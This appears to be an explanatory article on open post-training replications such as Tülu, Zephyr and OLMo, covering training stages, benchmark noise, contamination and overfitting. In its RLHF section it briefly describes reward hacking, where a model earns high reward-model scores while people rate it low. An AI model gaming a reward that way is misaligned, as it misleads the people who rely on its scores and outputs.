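# Benchmark gains and losses reported by open post-training replications

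## The training stages, the open reports and what their benchmarks measure

Post-training turns a pretrained language model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text, and it uses far less data. Most companies keep their post-training data and recipes private, but since 2023 a few research groups have published theirs, along with their models' scores on public tests, often after each training stage. Those scores are the main public evidence of which abilities improve, get worse or stay the same when a model learns to behave like an assistant.

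### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not post-trained. It produces plausible continuations of text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with a list of further questions. The boundary between base training and post-training is less clear than it used to be. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) deliberately mixed instruction data and written-out reasoning into a late phase of base training, so their base model had seen assistant-style text before post-training began.

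Each stage below starts from the previous stage's weights and updates them without changing the model's size. The stages differ in the data they use and the quantity they optimise.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** takes in prompts paired with example responses and trains the model to reproduce the responses. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, use a loss that amounts to this:

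$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{j:\, t_j \in Y} \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, t_j for the j-th token of the conversation, t_<j for all tokens before it, and Y for the set of tokens that belong to the responses. The term p_θ(t_j | t_<j) is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Prompt tokens serve as context but add nothing to the loss.

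This formula makes every response token a target, including mannerisms, whether the response is good or bad. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) first trained a model on all of UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model made capitalization errors and began answers by saying it had no personal experience, even when asked how to clean a car. They corrected the capitalization in the data, filtered the set to about 200,000 dialogues and trained again.

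**Preference tuning** trains a model on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt x, a preferred response y_c and a rejected response y_r. Either people or a model can judge the responses. For the chat models in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), annotators wrote a prompt and picked the better of two sampled responses, and Meta gathered 1,418,091 comparisons this way. Zephyr used UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts, each with four model responses scored by GPT-4. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and one of the other three, picked at random, became the rejected one. In *Tülu 3* (2024), Lambert, Morrison and colleagues added on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the model they were about to train.

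There are two common ways to learn from such pairs. The older one is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it needs a second network, the reward model r_φ, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Training chooses the reward model's weights φ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

where D is the set of comparisons, 𝔼 is the average over it and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model, called the policy and written π_θ, then generates its own responses y and adjusts its weights to maximise

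$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the initial policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities over responses have drifted from the reference, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalised. Touvron and colleagues found that the penalty stabilised training and reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores from the reward model but low ones from people. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on top of a simpler method that samples several answers per prompt and fine-tunes on the one with the highest reward.

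The other way is direct preference optimization (DPO), which does without a separate reward model. Its starting point is a mathematical fact about the objective above. For any given reward r, the best possible policy π* satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where Z(x) is a normalising term that depends on the prompt alone. Put this expression in place of r_φ in the reward model's objective and Z(x) cancels, because both responses answer the same prompt. What remains involves only the policy and the reference:

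$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_c) - h_\theta(y_r)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here h_θ(y) is the logarithm of a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. At the first step the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms, h_θ(y_c) and h_θ(y_r), are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. Because it depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, it can fall even while the preferred response becomes less probable, if the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. Lambert and colleagues used a variant that divides each logarithm by the length of its response, which is meant to offset human and model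 judges' tendency to favour long answers.

**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** trains on prompts whose answers a program can check. It keeps the KL-penalised objective but replaces the reward model with a checking function v(x, y), which returns a fixed reward α if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Lambert and colleagues set α to 10 after pilot runs. Their 29,946 prompts came from the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and from instructions with checkable constraints that follow the taxonomy of a third benchmark, IFEval. They also tested on all three benchmarks, using different questions, so those gains measure improvement on tasks very close to the training data.

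### The open reports

An open post-training replication runs some or all of these stages on a base model that outsiders can obtain, and its makers publish enough (data, code, settings, weights) for others to run it again. Such projects replicate the general pattern of OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT, SFT followed by preference tuning, rather than any particular company's numbers. They filled a gap in public post-training data. Lambert and colleagues checked Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by user votes, on November 20, 2024, and found that post-training data had not been released for any of the top fifty models.

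Llama 2 only partly meets the definition. Meta released the weights and a long account of the method but not the preference comparisons, so nobody outside Meta can repeat the RLHF stage. It still belongs in the series because it is the base model for later work and a standard point of comparison.

The fully open projects built on each other. Wang and colleagues compared twelve instruction datasets and combined seven of them into Tülu 1, an SFT-only recipe. Zephyr added DPO with no human annotation, in runs that typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) used Zephyr's DPO settings to train Tülu 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In *Accelerating the Science of Language Models*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) then applied the Tülu data and setup to OLMo, a base model whose pretraining data is also public.

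| Recipe | Year | Base model | Stages | What is public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 1 | 2023 | LLaMA, 7B to 65B; later Llama 2 | SFT | Models, data, code | Wang and colleagues |
| Llama 2-Chat | 2023 | Llama 2, 7B to 70B | SFT, RLHF | Models; no preference data | Touvron and colleagues |
| Zephyr | 2023 | Mistral 7B | SFT, DPO | Models, data, code | Tunstall and colleagues |
| Tülu 2 | 2023 | Llama 2, 7B to 70B | SFT, DPO | Models, data, code | Ivison and colleagues |
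| OLMo 1 | 2024 | OLMo, 1B and 7B | SFT, DPO | Models, pretraining data, code, logs, checkpoints | Groeneveld and colleagues |
| Tülu 3 | 2024 | Llama 3.1, 8B to 405B | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Models after each stage, data, code | Lambert and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 | 2024 | OLMo 2, sizes up to 32B | RLVR among them | Models and training data | Ettinger and colleagues, in passing |
| OLMo 3 | 2025 | OLMo 3, 7B and 32B | SFT, DPO, RLVR; also RLVR straight from the base model | Models, all data, code, logs, checkpoints | Ettinger and colleagues |

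(B stands for billions of parameters.) Six of the eight recipes come from the Allen Institute for AI and its collaborators, and they share authors, code and much of their test suite. The same rise or fall in Tülu 2, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be from three unrelated laboratories.

### What the tests contain

Most of the recurring benchmarks use short questions and compare the model's answer with a stored one. "Exact match" counts only identical answers as correct, while F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. A test is "few-shot" when the prompt includes a few solved examples, and it uses "chain of thought" when the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

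| Ability | Benchmark | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level |
| Knowledge | PopQA | Answer short questions about little-known people, places and things |
| Reasoning | BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) | Solve 23 kinds of difficult reasoning problem |
| Reasoning | DROP | Answer questions about a passage that take discrete steps, such as counting |
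| Mathematics | GSM8K | Solve grade-school word problems |
| Mathematics | MATH | Solve competition problems in algebra, calculus and other fields |
| Code | HumanEval | Complete a Python function from its description; the code must pass tests |
| Instruction following | IFEval | Obey constraints a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs |
| Chat | AlpacaEval | Respond to 805 instructions; a judge model compares each response with a reference |
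| Chat | MT-Bench | Answer a question and a follow-up in eight areas; GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Answer questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions |
| Safety | Tülu 3 safety average | Refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, across six tests |
| Safety | ToxiGen | Avoid hateful text about social groups; lower scores are better |
| Multilingual questions | TyDiQA | Find the answer in a given passage, in 11 languages |

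The ability labels only roughly describe what each benchmark measures. Lambert and colleagues point out that some MMLU questions need only recall, while others need logical reasoning. TyDiQA supplies the passage that contains the answer, so it tests reading in other languages more than knowledge or fluency. The six-part safety average mostly measures refusals, and only two of its parts, XSTest and WildJailbreakTest, include harmless prompts that a model should answer.

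Benchmarks with the same name can also test models differently. AlpacaEval originally compared responses with those of text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model. Version 2 compares them with GPT-4 Turbo and reports a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers. The same model could score 70 on the first version and 30 on the second. The Tülu reports give HumanEval results (under the name Codex-Eval in the first two) as pass@10, which requires one working program in ten attempts. Llama 2 reports pass@1, which allows a single attempt. For MMLU, Llama 2 shows the model five solved examples, while Tülu 3 shows none and asks the model to summarize its reasoning before answering.

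### Stage changes, averages and the alignment tax

The basic measure for comparing training stages is the stage change, which is a model's score on a test after a stage minus its score on the same test before that stage. The earlier score is often missing. The stage-by-stage tables in Tülu 3 begin with the SFT model, so they give stage changes for DPO and RLVR but not for SFT. Wang and colleagues did report scores for the base LLaMA on most tests, but left it out of AlpacaEval because it could barely follow instructions without extra prompting.

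Reports usually sum up a stage with an average, and an average can rise while most abilities fall. Take an invented model with four scores:

| Test | Before | After | Stage change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 60 | 57 | −3 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 39 | −1 |
| Code | 50 | 48 | −2 |
| Chat | 15 | 35 | +20 |
| Average | 41.25 | 44.75 | +3.5 |

The average rose by 3.5 points even though three of the four abilities got worse. Without the chat test, it would have fallen by 2. The choice of tests therefore affects how much each ability counts toward the average. Tülu 3 weights every test equally, and its suite includes both HumanEval and HumanEval+, which uses the same programming problems with stricter checks, so a change in coding ability is counted twice.

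The losses in such a table may be an alignment tax, a loss of ability on other tasks caused by training a model to follow instructions and preferences. This concern dates back to InstructGPT, whose scores fell on several public tests. Tunstall and colleagues ran four multiple-choice tests on Zephyr partly to check whether fine-tuning had damaged the base model's reasoning and truthfulness.

But a negative stage change does not establish the causal claim in the definition. A model may still be able to solve a problem but lose the point because it now phrases the answer in a way the scoring program doesn't recognise. Lambert and colleagues attribute many of the lowest scores in their comparison tables to models ignoring the answer format of the few-shot examples or falling into repetition.

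## Which score differences reflect a change in the model

An unrecognised answer format is only one reason a score can change while the model's ability stays the same. The prompt, the random seed, the training code and leaked test questions also change scores, and some of these effects are as large as the effect of a whole training stage.

### Prompts, answer extraction and evaluation versions

Lambert and colleagues added two fallbacks to the MATH scoring program to give credit for correct answers in the wrong format. The program now also accepts an answer in brackets or the text between the last two dollar signs, which enclose mathematics in the typesetting language LaTeX. This sometimes raised scores by up to 10 points without any change to a model. For comparison, the whole DPO stage raised the MATH score of Tülu 3 8B by 10.5 points.

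The prompt can matter even more. The same team compared two prompts on DeepMind Mathematics, a set of 56 kinds of mathematics question. One came from base-model testing and relied on solved examples. The other explained the task and answer format and asked for reasoning.

| Model | Solved examples | Instructions and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 20.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 21.2 | 54.7 |
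| Llama 3.1 8B after Tülu 2 SFT | 21.7 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after Tülu 2 SFT and DPO | 18.6 | 14.5 |

The models in the first and third rows share a base model. Their scores are about equal with one prompt and 26 points apart with the other. The last two rows are more worrying for anyone comparing training stages, because DPO appears to lower the score by 3.1 points with the first prompt and raise it by 0.9 with the second.

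A chat-style prompt doesn't help every model. On DROP, it raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from about 14 to 54 but lowered the older Tülu 2 DPO 7B's from about 42 to 28. Some tests are less sensitive to the prompt. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options, changing the prompt changed nine models' scores by at most 3.2 points.

Lambert and colleagues prefer chat-style prompts for their unseen tests because people use assistants that way. Such prompts seem right for comparing finished assistants, but they are a less fair measure of what SFT adds, since a base model has had little or no training on the chat format and will lose points for that alone.

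Even within one paper, the same model can have two scores on the same test. Tülu 3 8B SFT scores 65.9 on MMLU in the table of training stages and 62.1 in the table that compares SFT models. Its BBH scores in those tables are 69.7 and 67.9. The other ten scores are the same in both tables, so the most likely explanation is that the team reran two tests with different settings. Someone who takes the SFT scores from the second table and the DPO scores from the first would find that DPO adds 6.6 points on MMLU, but the gain within the first table is 2.8. On BBH, mixing the tables turns a loss of 1.0 into a gain of 0.8.

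Comparisons across model sizes have a similar problem, because the number of solved examples in the prompt differs. On MMLU, the 8B and 70B models were given none and the 405B model was given five. The counts were fifteen and three on PopQA, and three and none on BBH. Subtracting scores is safest within a single table, after checking the settings in its row labels.

### How large a difference has to be

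Training twice with the same recipe gives two different models, because the random seed affects details such as the order of the examples. Lambert and colleagues repeated their SFT stage with five seeds at 8B and three at 70B. The average scores on the development suite ranged from 59.8 to 60.1 at 8B and from 70.0 to 72.6 at 70B.

These runs give a rough threshold for trusting a difference. Let s be the standard deviation of the average across seeds. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of √2 · s, and the gap that chance alone would exceed one time in twenty is

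$$d = t\,\sqrt{2}\,s$$

The factor t would be 1.96 if s were known exactly. It is 2.78 with five seeds and 4.30 with three, because an estimate from so few runs is itself uncertain. (All of this assumes roughly normal variation.)

| Model | Averages by seed | s | Threshold if s is exact | Threshold given few seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 59.8, 59.8, 59.8, 59.9, 60.1 | 0.13 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
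| Tülu 3 70B SFT | 70.0, 71.8, 72.6 | 1.33 | 3.7 | 8.1 |

At 8B, a difference of half a point in the average score probably reflects a change in the model. At 70B, a difference below about 4 points between two single runs is not reliable evidence of a change, and three seeds are too few to show that even 4 points is enough. One poor run out of three accounts for much of the spread at 70B, so the larger model may not be inherently noisier.

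The data ablations at 8B pass this test. Removing one group of SFT data at a time lowered the average by 1.2 to 2.1 points. Those losses are slightly exaggerated because the baseline is the best of the five seeds, 0.2 points above their mean. The released 70B SFT model is also the best of its seeds, 1.1 points above their mean. Picking the best checkpoint of an RLVR run inflates a score in the same way.

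Most score differences between chat templates, the markers that separate user and assistant turns, are too small to show a change in the model. In an early version of the recipe, four templates averaged between 52.6 and 53.0. Only the Llama 3 template, at 51.6, was clearly lower.

The thresholds apply to comparisons between two separately trained SFT models. A DPO or RLVR stage starts from one particular SFT model, so the SFT seed affects the scores both before and after that stage. The relevant variation is between repeated runs of the later stage, which the seed comparison doesn't measure because it covers only SFT.

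Scores on a single test vary more between seeds than the average of all twelve. If the seed noise on the tests were independent and equally large, each test would have a standard deviation √12 times that of the average. At 8B this would be 0.45 points, which would put the threshold for one test at about 1.8 points.

Repeating the training still leaves out one source of chance, because every run answers the same questions. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the variance of a score into two parts:

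$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A(x,\epsilon)] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]$$

Here A(x, ε) is the model's score on question x with random seed ε. The first term is data noise, which comes from using a limited sample of possible questions. The second is prediction noise, which comes from the model's answers to the same question varying between attempts. Suppose two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions and get 50 and 52 right. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, another 100 questions could easily reverse their order.

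Most Tülu 3 tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token. This makes one model's answers repeatable, but Sida Wang warns that this holds only for that exact model. A small change in the weights can turn borderline answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

His measurements over more than 100,000 pairs of models suggest a simple rule. When two models answer the same N questions once each and get a share p of them right, the standard error of their difference is roughly

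$$\mathrm{SE}(A-B) \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For two unrelated sets of answers the variance would be twice as large. It is smaller here because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, with a correlation of about one half if the rule holds. Multiplying by 1.96 gives these thresholds, in points:

| Questions | Example | At 50% correct | At 80% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | Hard subset of BigCodeBench, a coding test | 8.1 | 6.4 |
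| 164 | HumanEval | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| 400 | JailbreakTrigger, part of the Tülu 3 safety average | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 1,725 | WildGuardTest, part of the same average | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 5,000 | MATH | 1.4 | 1.1 |

A better analysis can detect smaller differences. For a model scoring near 50% on HumanEval, Sida Wang calculates that a difference must reach 11 points to be detectable if the analysis ignores that both models saw the same questions, 8 if it pairs their answers by question, and between 2 and 4 if it also averages over many attempts. Tülu 3 8B lost 2.3 points on HumanEval during DPO, or about four problems. The test pools several attempts per problem, which helps, but even the best of these analyses might only just detect a loss that small. The model's HumanEval+ score also fell, by 2.8 points, but this adds little independent evidence because HumanEval+ uses the same problems.

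In the same paper, two training runs started from one checkpoint, and one of them stayed ahead on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. An unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference between them. A paired analysis, which compares the runs task by task, gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. Outsiders couldn't do this for Tülu 3 from the printed tables, but they could try it with the public models and the evaluation code, which saves the answer to each question.

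The more tests a table reports, the more likely it is that at least one difference will look significant by chance. With twelve independent tests, no real changes and a one-in-twenty threshold, that probability is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing evaluations, applies a correction for multiple comparisons to a public set of models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks are not statistically significant. It also warns that a 2-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise.

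A test with little noise can still fail to separate models. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compared the variation among ten one-billion-parameter models, trained with only the initial weights and data order changed, with the differences between 25 models built from different data recipes. HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, was steady from checkpoint to checkpoint but barely separated the recipes, while ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, separated them well despite being noisy. Ettinger and colleagues dealt with noise in base-model development by averaging over groups of related tasks, adding questions to noisy tasks and dropping some tasks.

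### Loss aggregation and mismatched settings

Two teams can use the same data and nominally the same settings and still produce different models. Lambert and colleagues discovered this when SFT models trained with their own code scored differently from models trained in other setups, such as on Google's TPU chips. They traced most of the gap to how Transformers, a widely used software library, averaged the loss.

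Suppose two responses have n₁ and n₂ tokens, and their losses summed over tokens are ℓ₁ and ℓ₂. If the GPU processes both together, the code computes the first formula below. If memory is short, the code can use gradient accumulation, which processes the responses one at a time and combines the results before updating the weights. In that case, the code computes the second formula.

$$L_{\text{token}} = \frac{\ell_1+\ell_2}{n_1+n_2} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{example}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\ell_1}{n_1}+\frac{\ell_2}{n_2}\right)$$

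If a batch contains responses of 10 and 90 tokens, averaging the loss over all tokens gives each token a weight of 1/100. Averaging within each response and then across the two gives each token a weight of 1/20 in the short response and 1/180 in the long one, so a token in the short response counts nine times as much. Averaging across several GPUs causes a similar distortion. How the batch is split should affect only speed and memory, but it also gives short answers more influence on training and long solutions less.

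The team fixed this by summing the loss over tokens instead of averaging it, which weights all tokens equally however the code divides the batch. This change requires a different learning rate, so the team tested several on Llama 3.0 with the Tülu 2 data and settled on 5 × 10⁻⁶ for two epochs.

A later replication had the same problem. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reran the last phase of base training for OLMo 2 1B and then its full post-training recipe, to study whether one can tell which documents a model has trained on. Its SFT code averaged the loss over each group of two examples, the default in the version used, while the Allen Institute's logged run and documented command both summed the loss. Averaging gives a pair of short responses as much weight as a pair of long ones.

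They found other mismatches. The names of the institute's RLVR experiments include learning rates of 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 9 × 10⁻⁷, but its published commands use 5 × 10⁻⁷. In base training, a configuration file sets one auxiliary loss term to 10⁻⁵, but the training program ignores that entry and applies 10⁻⁴. None of this undermines their own experiment, because both models they compared had the same post-training settings. They report no benchmark scores, so the effect on scores is unknown. The result is still a useful warning, because OLMo 2 is among the best-documented models and a careful team following its recipe ended up with a different SFT loss.

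### Leaked test questions

Contamination means that training data contains questions from the test. To find it, Lambert and colleagues looked for 8-grams, runs of eight consecutive tokens, that appear in both a test question and a training prompt. They counted a question as leaked if more than half of its tokens belonged to 8-grams shared with the same training example. They treated a dataset as contaminated if more than 2% of the questions in any benchmark had leaked into it.

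Several popular datasets failed badly:

| Training dataset | Benchmark | Share of benchmark questions found |
|---|---|---|
| Evol CodeAlpaca | HumanEval | 70.7% |
| DaringAnteater | MATH | 30.7% |
| NuminaMath-TIR | MATH | 18.2% |
| ShareGPT | TruthfulQA | 19.1% |
| LMSys Chat 1M | AlpacaEval | 46.5% |
| LMSys Chat 1M | GSM8K | 8.9% |

ShareGPT and LMSys Chat are collections of people's conversations with chatbots, which evidently include benchmark questions that people pasted in. The team removed every dataset that overlapped with their unseen tests. If a dataset overlapped with a development test, they removed it when the model did about as well without it. Otherwise they deleted only the matching examples, which made up 11.3% of the data in NuminaMath-TIR.

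Two rounds of this cleaning only slightly lowered the scores of an intermediate Tülu 3 mixture. That is mildly reassuring, though the drops could come from losing either leaked answers or relevant practice material, since deleting examples that resemble test questions removes both. The method also compares only prompts and misses paraphrases. The team tried a method based on similarity of meaning but found that it could not reliably tell a paraphrase from an ordinary question on the same subject.

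Lambert and colleagues include the UltraFeedback preference data among the datasets they modified because of contamination, and Tülu 3 uses a cleaned subset. UltraFeedback is not on their list of datasets that leaked more than 5% of a benchmark. But Zephyr and Tülu 2 used earlier versions of it, so leaked questions may have contributed to their DPO gains.

Cleaning the post-training data does not undo the base model's earlier exposure to questions. The OLMo 2 rerun gives some idea of how much such exposure matters. Banaei and colleagues prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one of each pair to insert into base training. For documents the model had not seen before, a single exposure raised the probability of each token by about 2% on average, relative to the document left out. For scientific papers inserted 32 times, the probability roughly doubled. About 89% of the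 single-exposure effect remained after SFT, DPO and RLVR. These figures do not directly measure the accuracy of answers, but they suggest that one copy matters much less than many.

Base-model contamination that survives post-training raises scores both before and after a stage, but with reinforcement learning, subtracting one score from the other may not remove its effect. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which meaningless rewards improved scores as much as correct ones did, on models whose late base training had included the test questions. They also cite work in which repairing the prompt template helped more than the reinforcement learning itself. For their own experiments applying RLVR directly to the base model, they removed training prompts that overlapped with the base model's data.

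### Development tests and unseen tests

A recipe can also fit its benchmarks without any leak, because developers try many mixtures and settings and keep what scores well. Lambert and colleagues checked for this with a second suite whose scores they did not look at during development. The suite has a new test for most skills, such as GPQA (expert-written science questions) for knowledge and AGIEval (admission exam questions) for reasoning. The table gives the change from the SFT model to the final model, after both DPO and RLVR.

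| Development test / unseen test | 8B: development | 8B: unseen | 70B: development | 70B: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU / GPQA | +2.3 | +3.8 | +4.2 | +4.7 |
| BBH / AGIEval | −1.9 | +3.1 | −0.7 | +1.8 |
| MATH / DeepMind Mathematics | +12.2 | +3.1 | +9.3 | +0.1 |
| HumanEval / BigCodeBench | −2.3 | −4.1 | −0.5 | +9.4 |
| IFEval / IFEval-OOD | +9.6 | +6.7 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Average scores on the unseen tests rose by 2.5 points at 8B and 3.4 at 70B, which supports the team's conclusion that the recipe generalises well. The team also says that the later stages improve performance on the harder unseen tests of reasoning and coding, but for coding this is true only at 70B. The 8B model went from solving 17 of the 148 BigCodeBench problems to solving 11, which is not an improvement, though the drop is too small to be reliable evidence that the model got worse.

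Mathematics is the clearest case of overfitting. The 70B model gains 9.3 points on MATH but only 0.1 on DeepMind Mathematics, the unseen test. The researchers suspect that formatting explains the difference. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, and their models kept using it on DeepMind Mathematics, where it interfered with both the reasoning and the scoring. If this is right, DPO and RLVR did change the model, but part of what it learned was the answer format for MATH.

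Without the mathematics data, the 8B SFT model scored 8.0 points lower on MATH and 9.0 lower on DeepMind Mathematics, so the gain from that data carried over from one benchmark to the other. The instruction-following gain from the synthetic "persona" data did not carry over. That data includes about 30,000 prompts built around the 25 kinds of constraint in IFEval. Removing all the persona data lowered the IFEval score by 19.2 points, while the IFEval-OOD score went from 17.6 to 18.0.

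IFEval-OOD works like IFEval but uses 52 other constraints, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. Models do far worse on it. Tülu 3 8B scores 82.4 on IFEval and 24.3 on IFEval-OOD, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 80.6 and 26.1. Lambert and colleagues take the gap as a sign that models in general overfit to IFEval. The gap alone is weak evidence, because the new constraints may be harder; one requires each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. The persona ablation is much stronger evidence, since it compares two versions of one model on both tests. Still, DPO and RLVR together added 6.7 points to Tülu 3 8B's IFEval-OOD score, so some of what the model learned about following instructions applied beyond IFEval's 25 constraints.

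An unseen suite also doesn't stay unseen. GPQA and AGIEval are now part of the regular post-training suite that Ettinger and colleagues use for OLMo 3. So is IFBench, a newer test that, like IFEval-OOD, uses checkable constraints outside IFEval's list. Their results for ten models include five whose IFEval scores are almost the same:

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 86.5 | 37.3 |
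| OLMo 2 32B Instruct | 85.8 | 36.4 |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B Thinking | 85.5 | 55.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.4 | 31.3 |
| K2-V2 70B Instruct | 85.3 | 57.7 |

The five models' scores differ by at most 1.2 points on IFEval but by up to 26.4 points on IFBench, where the model with the lowest IFEval score ranks first. At this level, a gain of a point or two on IFEval is very weak evidence of whether a model will follow kinds of instructions it hasn't practised.

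## What supervised fine-tuning raises and lowers

The 2023 Tülu 2 models show most directly what SFT does, because Ivison and colleagues ran the same tests on three sizes of Llama 2 before and after it. They trained each model for two passes over 326,154 examples, including chatbot conversations, worked reasoning, code and answers written by GPT-4.

| Test | 7B base | 7B SFT | Change | 13B base | 13B SFT | Change | 70B base | 70B SFT | Change |
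|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 41.8 | 50.4 | +8.6 | 52.0 | 55.4 | +3.4 | 64.5 | 67.3 | +2.8 |
| GSM8K | 12.0 | 34.0 | +22.0 | 25.0 | 46.0 | +21.0 | 55.5 | 73.0 | +17.5 |
| BBH | 39.3 | 48.5 | +9.2 | 48.9 | 49.5 | +0.6 | 66.0 | 68.4 | +2.4 |
| HumanEval | 26.8 | 36.9 | +10.1 | 32.5 | 49.0 | +16.5 | 60.1 | 68.5 | +8.4 |
| TyDiQA | 51.2 | 46.4 | −4.8 | 56.5 | 53.2 | −3.3 | 62.6 | 53.6 | −9.0 |

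Mathematics scores rose the most at every model size, followed by code. Scores on TyDiQA, the multilingual reading test, fell at every size. Toxicity fell and truthfulness scores rose. The effect on chat is unknown because the team didn't run AlpacaEval on the base models.

Most of these differences are too large to be noise from the choice of questions. Every GSM8K score in the Tülu 1 and Tülu 2 tables is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 questions. Sida Wang's rule would then put the noise threshold at 6 or 7 points, far below the gains in the table. The 0.6-point rise on BBH at 13B is effectively no change. But each model comes from a single training run, so the seed could account for some of the smaller differences.

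### Stronger base models gain less

The average gain over the five tests falls from 9.0 points at 7B to 7.6 at 13B and 4.4 at 70B. Wang and colleagues saw a steeper decline with the earlier Tülu 1 mixture. The table gives their stage changes.

| Base model | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | HumanEval | TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | +13.3 | +15.0 | +5.5 | +8.6 | +5.1 |
| LLaMA 13B | +7.0 | +26.0 | +4.0 | +7.3 | +2.4 |
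| LLaMA 30B | +3.1 | +17.0 | +2.4 | +5.2 | −3.4 |
| LLaMA 65B | +0.5 | +9.0 | −3.7 | +2.5 | −0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | +7.4 | +25.0 | +4.9 | +7.1 | +1.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | +0.3 | +28.0 | +1.7 | +6.4 | +2.3 |

(The paper prints the HumanEval gain for Llama 2 13B as 7.4, but its own scores, 32.5 and 38.9, differ by 6.4.)

Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT does little for abilities already strong in the base model and can make the model forget some of them. The two 13B rows suggest that the base model's strength matters as well as its size. LLaMA 13B gained 7.0 points on MMLU from a starting score of 42.3, while Llama 2 13B, which was trained on twice as much text and started at 52.0, gained almost nothing from the same examples.

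The multilingual loss also depends on the training data. On Llama 2 7B and 13B, the Tülu 1 mixture slightly raised TyDiQA scores, while the Tülu 2 mixture lowered them. At 70B, Tülu 1 lowered the score by 5.8 points and Tülu 2 by 9.0. Ivison and colleagues note that the Tülu 2 mixture is mostly English and was not designed to include other languages, so forgetting is a plausible cause. F1 scoring may exaggerate the loss, because a model that learned to answer in full sentences can lose points against a short reference answer even when it is right.

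### Why a weak base model can gain so much

In 2024 Groeneveld and colleagues trained OLMo 7B on nearly the same data as Tülu 2. Their results include the base model and both later stages:

| Test | Base | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 28.3 | 47.3 | 46.1 |
| GSM8K | 8.5 | 15.5 | 11.0 |
| BBH | 31.7 | 36.9 | 35.8 |
| TyDiQA | 32.3 | 35.2 | 21.7 |
| HumanEval | 21.4 | 28.6 | 27.8 |
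| AlpacaEval | not run | 57.0 | 69.3 |
| ToxiGen (lower is better) | 81.4 | 14.4 | 1.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 31.6 | 41.2 | 52.0 |

Every score improved during SFT, but DPO then reversed part of the gain on four tests and lowered TyDiQA well below the base model's score. The most striking gain during SFT was 19 points on MMLU. MMLU questions have four options, and the base model's score of 28.3% was barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that the model knew almost nothing before SFT and then learned a great deal from a chat dataset.

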